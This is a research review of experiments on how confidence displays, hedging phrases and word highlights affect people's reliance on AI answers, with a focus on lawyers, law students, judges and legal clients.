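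### One set of answers, four displays

The main finding of *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) is that the detail of a display matters. The study gave eight hard yes-or-no medical questions to each of 192 people in the United States, mostly university graduates and none in medical jobs. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, had written the answers, and four of the eight were wrong. Everyone saw the same text and could follow its links or search Google before deciding.

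The researchers split the participants into four groups of 48. One group saw no confidence signal. The others saw one of these:

- **Score for the whole answer:** a red bar showing how uncertain the model was, based on a percentage that the model stated.
- **Scores for reasoning steps:** a diagram that linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- **Word highlights:** red shading over words to which the model had given a low probability, with a control for hiding the paler ones.

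| Display | Agreed with the AI | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole-answer score | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning-step scores | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Word highlights | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Word highlights raised agreement, with an odds ratio of 1.62. This means that the odds of agreeing with the AI were 62% higher than with no signal, after allowing for differences between people and questions. Acceptance rose by about six percentage points for right answers and by about the same for wrong ones, so the extra agreement gained the participants nothing. (The split between right and wrong answers is only a rough guide, because the study found no significant evidence that the displays differed in this respect.)

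Reasoning-step scores did not change agreement but reduced checking. Participants who saw them clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group with no signal (odds ratio 0.42). They searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2%, though the odds ratio of 0.81 indicates a weaker effect than those percentages suggest. They also reported relying on the AI for 74.3% of questions, compared with 67.5% (odds ratio 1.87).

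The checks people still made were better targeted, though. People who saw the reasoning-step scores searched the web on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right. The group with no signal showed no significant difference. The scores may have led people to check the doubtful answers, but people who saw them still accepted wrong answers about as often as the group with no signal.

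None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or the time people took. Perhaps participants' own checks weren't very effective. One participant reported verifying answers carefully through web searches and feeling very confident, but got half the questions right.

The whole-answer and reasoning-step scores lowered participants' confidence in their own answers. On a five-point scale, confidence averaged 4.25 with no signal, 4.09 with the whole-answer score and 3.96 with the reasoning-step scores. These are drops of 0.23 and 0.40 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. Participants who saw word highlights agreed with the AI more than the group with no signal, but were not significantly less confident in their own answers. The effect on confidence in the AI is unclear, because the main analysis found no significant differences and a later exploratory analysis ranked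 the groups in a different order.

The study has some limits that matter for drafting tools. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left the model's scores uncalibrated to match what current tools might display, so a better signal could have had better effects. Each display also used a different scoring method, so it is impossible to tell whether the word highlights raised agreement because they were fine-grained, were based on word probabilities or were shaded red. The researchers planned the sample to detect odds ratios of about 2, so they could easily have missed a modest change in accuracy.

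### "I'm not sure, but"

Plain statements of doubt worked better in an older experiment. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested 404 people on eight yes-or-no medical questions from the same collection as the 2026 study. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and again half were wrong. For one group, half of the answers opened with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for another, half opened with an impersonal one such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like". A third group saw answers without hedges, and a fourth had no AI.

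| Group | Agreed with the AI | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges lowered users' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy, and both changes were statistically significant. The impersonal hedges moved both figures in the same direction, but not significantly. Since half of the answers were right, the table implies that first-person hedges cut acceptance of wrong answers by very roughly 15 percentage points and left acceptance of right answers almost unchanged. This calculation is approximate because the figures are estimates from a statistical model. It fits the exploratory analysis, in which the researchers attributed the gain in accuracy to less overreliance.

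This result is odd because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random. A right answer was as likely to begin with "I'm not sure" as a wrong one, so the phrase didn't indicate which answers to doubt. The hedges most likely reminded people that the system could be wrong. The group that saw first-person hedges was about as accurate on hedged answers (75.7%) as on the others (73.6%), as we would expect from a general reminder. People also reported using their own web searches for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the rest. But averaged over all the answers, this group did not report significantly more searching than the group with no hedges, so the explanation is only partly confirmed.

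A general reminder is valuable when the system is wrong half the time, and the group without AI did best. With a tool that is wrong one time in twenty, the same reminder would mostly lead people to check correct answers. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system, scoring 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 among those who saw none. One of them called the system "very non-committal". A vendor that measures customer satisfaction more carefully than customers' errors would have a reason to remove the hedges.

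#### Small differences in wording

The choice of phrase can matter as much as the decision to hedge. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened in different ways:

| Phrase before the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
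| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Reliance differs by 32 percentage points between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", though the two phrases mean much the same in ordinary speech. The percentages rise in steps of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, so the exact gap is uncertain. Even so, a vendor that put an 80% score into words could apparently change what its users do by choosing one near-synonym over another.

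Expressing some doubt can increase users' trust. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which medium levels of expressed uncertainty had this effect. A mild hedge may make a system sound thoughtful. The added trust would be welcome if the system deserved it, but harmful if the hedged answer cited an invented case.

#### What readers infer from the text itself

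When a memorandum has no confidence signal, people still infer confidence from the writing. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines how well they do this. In experiments with 301 people and three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o), participants read the AI's explanation of an answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right, without seeing the model's own confidence.

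The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROC values of about 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The readers' estimates reached only about 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, the readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about reliability that did not reach the readers.

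People had more confidence in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and the least confidence in a single line with no explanation. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single line). A four-page memorandum could therefore be convincing partly because of its length.

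Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident in an answer when the wording was more confident. In the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers selected these cases after the experiment, so no participant worked with a system whose hedges consistently matched its internal confidence. People who used such a system might learn to take the hedges more seriously.

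Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants read the AI's answer and then chose their own, and matching the AI's wording to its confidence did not make their choices more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so knowing that an answer was doubtful did not help them much in finding a better one. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of the same questions.

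### Which words should a highlight mark?

Highlights are attractive to someone reviewing a four-page draft because they point to specific places in the text. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested highlights on code completions from OpenAI's 2022 Codex model. The study is old and small, with 30 programmers and three tasks, but its design is unusually informative because it varied the source of the highlights while displaying them the same way.

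In one experiment, programmers had to fix flawed code that Codex had written. They worked with no highlights, with highlights on the code to which Codex had given the lowest probability, or with highlights on the code that a programmer was most likely to change. The low-probability highlights didn't help on any of several measures. Programmers finished faster and edited the code more selectively when the highlights marked likely changes.

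An example from the study shows why. The low-probability highlight fell on a function name that needed no fix. The model had given the name a low probability because many others would have worked equally well. The highlight for likely changes fell on a "1" that should have been "-1". In the associate's memorandum, a highlight based on word probabilities might mark an unusual verb and leave the false ruling in *Carver* unmarked, because predictable wording gets no highlight even when it is false.

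Vasconcelos and colleagues built the successful highlights by having other programmers correct the same code and calculating how many of them changed each piece. A working tool would not have those corrections, so the result is close to a best case. The researchers suggest learning from large records of real use instead, and a law firm that logs edits would be collecting the right kind of data. The firm would have to separate corrections of substance from changes of style, or the tool would learn to highlight punctuation and other matters of style.

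### Percentages on the screen

When a percentage is badly calibrated, readers seem to adopt the error. Sun and colleagues, who found inflated confidence in tests of five models, also ran an experiment in which people answered a yes-or-no reasoning question and estimated the chance that they were right. Some then saw only an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, all now older models, while others also saw the model's stated confidence. Everyone could then revise their response.

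Seeing the AI's answer, with or without its confidence percentage, raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points. Adding the percentage gave no significant gain in accuracy. People's overconfidence, which was about 4 points at the start, grew by 4.2 points among those who saw only the answer and by 7.6 points among those who also saw the percentage.

Among people who had been unsure of their own answers, overconfidence grew by 7.0 points when they saw only the model's answer and by 14.1 points when they also saw its confidence percentage. People who had been sure of themselves hardly changed. When the model's confidence was between 80% and 90%, participants became more overconfident without gaining any accuracy. They read 85% as strong support for the answer, although it was low for these models and closer to a reason for doubt.

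Overconfidence does the most harm when someone must decide how much to risk on an answer. Sun and colleagues use an economic model to show that overconfidence can lead people to invest too much, and that the loss can outweigh the benefit of more accurate answers. For example, a client who is told that his claim is probably within the time limit must decide how much to spend on suing.

#### Probabilities for every option

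A percentage may be more useful to people if they can compare it with the percentages for the other possible answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed participants the AI's probability for each possible answer on visual puzzles and on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The LSAT questions test verbal logic and require no knowledge of law. The AI was right 60% of the time. Each group had 20 people.

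On the LSAT questions, people who saw only the AI's answer accepted 62.5% of its right answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. People who also saw the probabilities accepted 55.0% and corrected 35.0%. Overreliance seems to have fallen and underreliance to have risen, as in the example with 100 outputs. Overall accuracy was slightly lower with the probabilities, at 47.0% compared with 48.5% without them. The differences could easily be due to chance because the groups were so small. "Corrected" is a strict measure, because participants had to find the right option as well as reject the AI's.

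AI-written explanations worked much better on these questions. People who saw one accepted 89.2% of right answers and corrected 47.5% of wrong ones, and their accuracy reached 72.5%. But on the visual puzzles, the group with AI explanations corrected the fewest errors (16.2%) and the group with probabilities corrected the most (37.5%), although the differences were not statistically significant. This is possibly because readers can test a verbal argument by thinking it through, but have trouble comparing a written explanation with a pattern of shapes.

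Cohen and colleagues also calculated how the puzzle group that was shown probabilities would have scored under a simple rule. Software would keep the AI's answer whenever the AI's most probable option was far enough ahead of the next, and would otherwise keep the participant's. Accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5%. The figure may be optimistic because the researchers applied the rule to answers they already had. But it suggests that the probabilities contained useful information that participants didn't fully use.

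### Numbers, phrases and highlights compared

Research on displays commonly divides them into numbers, graphics and words, as *U-Lens* (2026) does in its review of earlier work. A highlight is a kind of graphic. For the false account of *Carver*, the three might look like this:

| Format | In the memorandum | What the experiments found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "60% confident" beside the sentence | Higher overconfidence and no clear gain in accuracy (Sun and colleagues); less confidence in one's own answer (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Looks exact even when it is badly calibrated |
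| Phrase | "I'm not sure, but the court seems to have held" | Higher accuracy with a first-person phrase (Kim and colleagues) | Small changes in wording can have large effects |
| Highlight | Red shading over the ruling | More agreement with right and wrong answers alike (Villavicencio and colleagues); faster work when it marked likely errors (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Unmarked text may look safe |

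The table does not rank the formats, because none of these experiments showed people the same underlying confidence as a number, a phrase and a highlight. Each row therefore mixes the effect of the format with that of the signal behind it. The "number" format also covers both a single figure for a whole answer and a set of figures for all the options, which put different demands on the reader.

People's preferences are a little clearer. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found phrases more intuitive than numbers, and even experts misread numbers and charts. The programmers who tested highlights strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they found distracting. But people didn't always do better with the displays they liked. The puzzle participants rated the probabilities highest but did not do significantly better with them, while the LSAT participants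 rated the AI's explanations highly and did best with them.

Unlike a number or a color, a phrase can also say what the doubt is about. "I had only a summary of this opinion" would give the associate a reason to open *Carver*, while "60%" or a red stripe would not. In the 2026 medical study, some participants complained that they didn't understand how the tool had arrived at its certainty and so didn't know what to do about it. The experiments above mostly tested general hedges, so it is still unknown whether specific ones work better.

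### Does a signal prompt a check or replace one?

A confidence signal may prompt users to check the work, they may rely on it instead of checking, or they may stop noticing it.

The effect with the most support is prompting users to check. Participants searched more when an answer opened with "I'm not sure", and one person who saw the whole-answer score wrote, "At around 50%, I had to really dig". There is also slight evidence of this effect outside the laboratory. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed what users wrote next in 489,283 exchanges from real conversations with AI systems. After a response that made a checkable claim, users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, 28.7% of the time. Of the 11 response features the researchers examined, only uncertain wording was linked more closely to checking than to disputing, and the link was small.

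That study can't show that hedging causes users to check answers, because a hard question may make both the system hedge and the user sceptical. It also counts "Are you sure?" as a check, although that question goes back to the system that wrote the answer. The records do not include searches or clicks outside the conversation, the checks that would matter most to a lawyer.

The reasoning-step diagram is the best example of a signal that replaces a check. It showed arguments for and against the answer, with a figure on each, and people who saw it opened far fewer sources. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants treated it as a form of internal verification. One participant wrote that they hadn't checked because the tool had summarized "all key information". In the memorandum example, a diagram would omit *Dunn*. It could give 90% to the argument from *Adams* and 80% to the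 argument from *Carver*, and the associate might compare the two figures without opening either case.

There is less direct evidence for the third possibility, that people stop noticing a signal once it is everywhere. Some participants in the 2026 study called the word highlights "visual noise", while others found them a useful guide to what needed checking. But participants in these experiments had little time to grow tired of a signal. The two medical studies took people a little over 20 minutes and eight questions, whereas a lawyer might see the same red shading every working day for a year.

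A tool that flags low-confidence answers may give too many warnings. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published tests and finds that confidence signals usually separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to discard more than half of its right answers to bring the error rate down to 5%. If a tool flagged answers instead of discarding them, then out of 100 answers, 75 right and 25 wrong, it might leave 37 right and 2 wrong ones unflagged. It would flag the other 61, and 38 of those warnings would be false alarms. An associate who opened the sources for 61 flagged answers a day and found nothing wrong with most of them would probably start skipping some.

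The tool could use a stricter threshold and flag fewer answers, but then it would miss more errors, and the user might assume that unflagged answers are safe. Only a signal that better separates right answers from wrong ones would reduce both unneeded warnings and missed errors.

### Why the results conflict

The two medical experiments are the hardest to reconcile, because first-person hedges improved accuracy in one and none of the displays did in the later one, even though both used the same number of questions from the same collection, with the same share of wrong answers. The type of display is a better explanation than the quality of the signal, which can't account for the difference because the hedges that worked were random. A reader can't easily miss "I'm not sure" at the start of an answer, whereas a bar or a patch of shading needs interpreting. Public attitudes may have changed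 as well. With no signal, participants agreed with the AI about 81% of the time in the 2023 experiment and 67% in the later one, and many of the later participants wrote that they already knew AI systems make things up. If people are already sceptical, a reminder adds little. Nobody has tested the two displays side by side on the same people, so the effects of display and scepticism can't yet be separated.

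The findings on word highlights conflict more directly. Highlights raised agreement in the 2026 study. But *PaperTrail* (2026) surveys earlier experiments in which uncertainty cues on individual words reduced overreliance, though they often slowed people down and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. It also cites a laboratory study in which confidence highlighting helped people catch errors. The quality of the signal probably does matter here, since one set of highlights helped in the programming study and another, displayed in the same way, did not. Highlights can direct people to errors only if they fall on errors. If they fall mostly on harmless words, a reader may conclude that the rest of the text has been checked, which would explain why agreement also rose for wrong answers.

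Chance could also explain some of these results. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three displays with no display on about a dozen measures, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two of those comparisons would come out significant even if no display had any effect. The rise in agreement when participants saw word highlights only just passed the threshold. The drop in link clicks is less likely to be due to chance, because it is large and consistent with the drop in searches and participants' self-reports.

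The difference in tasks explains why better-matched hedges did not improve decisions for Steyvers and colleagues, while even random ones did for Kim and colleagues. In Kim's medical experiment, people could open the sources and search the web, so doubting an answer could lead them to a better one. In Steyvers's multiple-choice experiment, they had only their own knowledge and the AI's explanation. The associate is closer to the medical participants because she has a legal database open, and unlike them, she was trained to read what she finds there.

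## Do lawyers, other advisers and their clients respond in the same way?

The associate's legal training might make her more sceptical than the participants in those experiments, or just more confident in her own judgement. There is very little direct evidence either way. The studies of law students, legal staff and judges described below tested either AI help as a whole or citations, highlights and risk scores. None gave practising lawyers the same AI output with and without a signal of how likely it was to be right.

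*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 study in which two legally trained employees reviewed AI-written summaries of complaints, the documents that start American lawsuits. When the tool shaded the words that had most influenced the summary, the average review time fell from 148 seconds to 83, and the two employees expressed more trust in the summaries. However, the shading did not show how confident the tool was. Faster reviews and greater trust also help only if reviewers still catch the errors, and two people are too few to settle that.

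### Clients who can't see who wrote the advice

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on how lay people in the UK respond to legal advice. They wrote 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real questions on an internet forum. GPT-4o answered all 18, and three lawyers each answered the questions in their own field. In the first two experiments, every participant read nine answers from the model and nine from the lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each one.

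The first experiment had 100 participants, and the researchers told only half of them who had written each answer. The second experiment used 78 new people, none of whom were told who had written the answers.

| Experiment | People | Author shown | Rating of the model's advice | Rating of the lawyers' advice | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | No | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 50 | Yes | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.15 (not significant) |
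| 2 | 78 | No | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.37 |

When people were not told who wrote the advice, they were more willing to act on the model's advice both times. The preference was small, at half a point or less on a nine-point scale.

In the third experiment, 110 other people rated how likely each answer was to come from a lawyer or a language model. Their AUROC was 0.59, which is better than chance (0.5), but a client could still easily mistake one for the other.

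Naming the author seems to help the lawyers. People who knew who had written the advice rated the lawyers 0.56 points higher, and the model 0.19 points higher, than people who didn't know. Schneiders and colleagues suspect that people felt they ought to trust a lawyer more. The evidence that disclosure narrows the gap between the lawyers and the model is weak, though, because the result only just reached statistical significance.

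The researchers in these experiments did not check whether any of the advice was right, so the results don't show that clients overrely on chatbots. The comparison was also a little unfair to the lawyers, who were unpaid and had to answer in a paragraph, which lawyers rarely do for clients. People's general opinions of AI may not reliably predict how they react to a particular text. One respondent in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a public opinion study, wrote that they "would never rely on it in a legal dispute". Someone with that view could still prefer the model's answer if they didn't know its source.

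#### Difficult prose as a confidence signal

The model's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words compared with 170, but harder to read. They scored 72 on Lix, a readability index that rises with longer sentences and words, while the lawyers' answers scored 57. A score of 60 already counts as very difficult. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality.

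If so, difficult prose acts as an unintended confidence signal that need not reflect accuracy. Length can't explain the preference, because people here preferred the shorter answers, whereas participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had more confidence in longer explanations.

Tone is another possible explanation, since lawyers tend to hedge and language models often sound certain. In one question, a man's father had received a ticket under "the Road Traffic Offenses law". The lawyer wrote "I presume" the notice concerned the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and explained what would follow if it did. The model used the client's wording and described what the law prohibits. The lawyer's hedge was useful because the client could check the presumption against the ticket, but a client might think it meant the lawyer was less sure of the law.

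The experiments can't separate the two explanations, because the researchers varied neither complexity nor hedging on its own. Under either explanation, the client with the late claim might trust a chatbot's fluent answer more than a cautious letter from his lawyers, for reasons unrelated to the time limit.

### Students who have met invented cases

John and colleagues, who audited three chatbots on Indian contract law, also surveyed 380 undergraduate law students in India. Of these, 160 had come across invented citations repeatedly, 140 occasionally and 80 never. The students also rated how often they checked AI citations against a legal database. Those who had seen invented citations repeatedly averaged 4.2 out of 5, and those who never had averaged 2.8.

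The survey questioned everyone only once, so it can't show that encountering invented cases taught students to check. Checking may equally well have led to the encounters, because a student who never looks up a case will seldom learn that it is invented. Suppose two students each receive 50 citations, five of them invented. One looks up 40 and finds about four fakes, while the other looks up five and probably finds one or none. The first student would report more checking and more encounters even if the fakes had not changed her habits.

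A third factor, such as year of study, could also produce the pattern, since final-year students might both use AI more and check more carefully. The students also reported their own habits, and someone who remembers being caught out may overstate how careful they have become. John and colleagues recruited a convenience sample of people who were easy to reach, and acknowledge that their survey doesn't establish a cause.

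### Trials with law students

Randomised trials avoid the problem of which came first. The early trials mainly measured the quality of the work and how quickly it was done. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Newer tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), which tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, and Vincent AI, a legal tool that searches for sources. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of six tasks, and Vincent AI did not add hallucinations. In an earlier version of the study, with 127 students, the quality of work improved in four of the six tasks, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025).

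A good average grade doesn't show whether students rejected the tool's mistakes, but a trial on debt-collection cases in Los Angeles comes closer to measuring this. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can enter a default judgment for the plaintiff, but its staff should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, asked 66 law students to check 12 cases each, with about 55 pages of documents per case.

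The researchers randomly gave some of the students an AI assistant. For each requirement, it displayed "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", a short explanation, and quotations linked to the page they came from, but no confidence score. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took about a quarter less time per requirement. Their confidence in their own answers rose by 2.2 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. These results are more encouraging than those of the experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which AI answers made people more overconfident.

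One of the seven requirements resembles the question in the associate's memorandum. Students had to find the date of the debtor's last payment and decide whether the creditor had sued within four years. Accuracy rose from 78% to 88%. The published rates imply roughly these numbers:

| 204 reviews in each group | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Real defects caught, out of 32 | 29 | 31 |
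| Sound claims wrongly rejected, out of 172 | 42 | 23 |

Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from fewer false alarms. The students had already caught most of the real defects without help, so the assistant could do little to improve detection.

Students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. This lowered their accuracy less than the assistant's correct recommendations raised it. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. On the seventh they were less accurate, so they must sometimes have rejected correct recommendations.

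Citations may have made the assistant's mistakes easier to find, but Worledge and colleagues did not test the assistant without citations. The form of help seems to matter. In an experiment with 206 law students, Nielsen and colleagues found that AI highlighting in a complaint cut the time for a task by 30% with no measured loss of quality. A one-sentence AI summary changed neither speed nor quality, and students given both saved less time than those given only the highlights.

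#### Does skill reduce overreliance?

None of these trials compared students with experienced lawyers, so the best evidence on the effect of skill comes from differences among the students. In the GPT-4 trial, the least skilled students gained the most. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) also found that the benefit on law exams depended heavily on a student's starting level.

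In a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota, revising with AI often improved weaker legal memos but sometimes made stronger ones worse, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. About 100 students wrote a memo without AI and then revised it with AI. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study, adds that students had 20 minutes to revise and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now an old model.

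A strong student who replaces her own good paragraph with a worse one from the model has relied on it too much, despite her skill. But some of this pattern could be a statistical artefact, because a memo that got an unusually high mark partly by luck would probably get a lower one on the next version whatever the student did. Every student used AI for the revision, so there was no comparison group to show the size of this effect.

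Experience in another profession didn't reliably protect people from wrong advice either. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers received right and wrong advice from chatbots. In ambiguous cases, their odds of following the advice were about five times as high when it was right as when it was wrong, so they could partly tell the two apart. But with one version of the chatbot, they trusted every piece of wrong advice. The versions differed in how they framed the advice, for example by appealing to authority, not in how much confidence they displayed.

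### Judges and risk scores

Judges have much more experience with numbers from software. In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again. The score predicts a defendant's behaviour rather than measuring whether the software is right, but judges' responses to it show how experienced decision-makers treat a figure they are free to ignore.

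Judges often seem to ignore risk scores. Nielsen and colleagues review a 30-month randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, whose preliminary results showed that the scores had little effect on judges' decisions. In another trial, in Polk County, Iowa, some decisions became more lenient and others set harsher terms. A study of Virginia found that judges were more lenient than the score suggested with young defendants and less lenient with Black defendants, and that the overall rate of imprisonment did not fall. In Travis County, Texas, decisions became less punitive after the scores were introduced, as the county had intended. The review also cites an estimate that about half of the practitioners who had to use such tools complied only formally, and evidence that the effect on judges fades as they return to old habits.

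Explaining a defendant's score had little effect on judges' decisions in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022). Researchers showed eight judges how the score would differ if the facts were different. The judges found this confusing at first. Four received extra training and could then summarise the explanations correctly, but they still didn't change their decisions.

Underreliance may therefore be as great a risk with experts as overreliance. The associate could see "60% confident" beside the account of *Carver*, decide to trust her own judgement instead and not open the opinion. But the judges' behaviour isn't clear evidence of underreliance, because there is no agreed right answer to compare their decisions with. A judge who departs from the score may have relevant information that the software lacks.

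A judge who claims to ignore a number may also be mistaken. *Man and machine* (2026) lists research that found anchoring in judges, meaning that their decisions moved towards a figure they had seen. Judges can also miss invented text. In *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) argues that fluent AI output encourages overreliance among professionals and gives the example of Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey. In July 2025 he withdrew an opinion that contained fabricated quotations and referred to a case that apparently never existed. This incident shows that even senior professionals can make such mistakes, though not how common they are.

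### What differs in real practice

A lawyer who files an invented case risks a fine and her reputation, while the Los Angeles students received a $100 gift card and a free dinner. Liability should make lawyers more careful than the people in experiments, but the sanctions cases show that it doesn't always, and the Indian survey suggests the same. In that survey, 81.6% of the students knew that submitting invented cases could lead to contempt of court proceedings, and 52.6% checked AI output only "sometimes". Because these figures add up to more than 100%, at least 34% of the students knew about the risk and still checked only sometimes.

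Time pressure probably has the opposite effect. The students in Los Angeles had up to ten minutes per case, whereas the court's own lawyers have about four. The court had granted all 92 requests for default judgment in one of the researchers' samples, although six had defects serious enough to bar a judgment. People with four minutes miss more on their own, so an assistant might help them more, but they might also accept more of its mistakes. The Minnesota researchers advise lawyers not to use AI under artificially tight deadlines or when they are tired, but their trial did not compare deadlines.

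When a signal raises a doubt, a lawyer can check the sources, but they aren't always in one place. Everything the Los Angeles students needed was in the case file, whereas *Dunn* could be anywhere in the case law. Some lawyers also work under tighter limits than the associate. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, 17 people who work in public defence named cost and confidentiality among the obstacles to using AI, and these could also limit how they check its output.

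Another difference is that a lawyer who uses the tool daily can form her own view of it. Earlier research cited in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) found that a system's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its answers, but that the accuracy they had observed more strongly affected whether they accepted those answers. That should help lawyers if they can observe accuracy well. But the associate may have found one invented case in her last 50 memoranda and missed ten omitted decisions. She would then believe that the tool was right 98% of the time, and might mistake a warning of 60% confidence for a display fault.

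Practising lawyers probably catch more errors than lay participants when they open the sources, but it is much less certain that they open them more often. The answer is even less clear for surveyors, tax advisers and financial advisers, because their sources, deadlines and penalties differ from those in all of these studies.

### From the tool to the client

The associate is only the first reader. The partner and the client will make decisions too, and neither will see the tool's screen. Suppose the tool had been unsure about *Carver*. The doubt might disappear like this:

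| Stage | Text | What happens to the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's screen | "I'm not sure, but the court in *Carver* seems to have held that time runs from discovery." Shaded red, 60% confident | Fully visible |
| Associate's memorandum | "It appears that the court in *Carver* held that time runs from discovery." | Shading and number lost when she pastes the text; the first-person phrase becomes impersonal |
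| Partner's version | "In *Carver*, the court held that time runs from discovery." | She cuts "it appears" as padding |
| Letter to the client | "On balance, we consider that you can still sue." | A general hedge replaces the specific one |
| Client's understanding | "My lawyers think I can sue." | Gone |

Each edit is reasonable on its own, but the associate's could matter a good deal, even though it looks the most harmless. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which first-person hedges made people less willing to act on the AI's answer, while impersonal hedges had no significant effect. The participants were reading a search engine's answers, however, and a partner may respond differently to "it appears" in an associate's memorandum.

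The partner is used to memoranda from junior lawyers, who usually say when they haven't read a case. She therefore also takes the lack of a caveat as a sign that somebody has read *Carver*, when in fact the caveat was lost in editing.

Lawyers often qualify their advice, partly because the law is uncertain and partly to protect themselves, so the hedge in the letter may tell the client little about how doubtful the advice is. Suppose the firm sends 100 letters, 20 of which depend on a point that somebody at the firm seriously doubted. If all 100 contain "on balance", a client who reads the phrase still has a 20% chance of holding one of the doubtful letters, the same as without it. He would know that his letter was one of the 20 only if the firm kept the phrase for those letters. A client who has received many letters from lawyers may have learned to skip such phrases.

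The client doesn't always need to hear about the doubt. If the associate had read *Carver* in full and confirmed the ruling, she would have been right to delete "I'm not sure". The danger is that the partner can't tell whether she checked a sentence or only tidied it up. If the firm logs what was on the screen, the 60% will also stay in the file, where the client's next lawyer may find it and ask why nobody told the client.

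The firm should therefore settle its doubts about the tool before it writes to the client. It would be strange to tell a client "We have read only a summary of *Carver*," and an associate about to do so would probably read the opinion first. The letter should still mention a disagreement between courts, because checking can't remove it.

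## What helps users check better than a confidence score?

The associate can settle her doubt about *Carver* by reading the opinion, but a score beside the sentence doesn't make that easier. Her tool could instead link to its sources, compare each claim with the passage it cites, or ask for her own answer before it shows the draft. It could also decline to answer and send the question to someone more senior.

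### Sources and visible contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on source links, from a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer came with an explanation and whether it came with three clickable sources.

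| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
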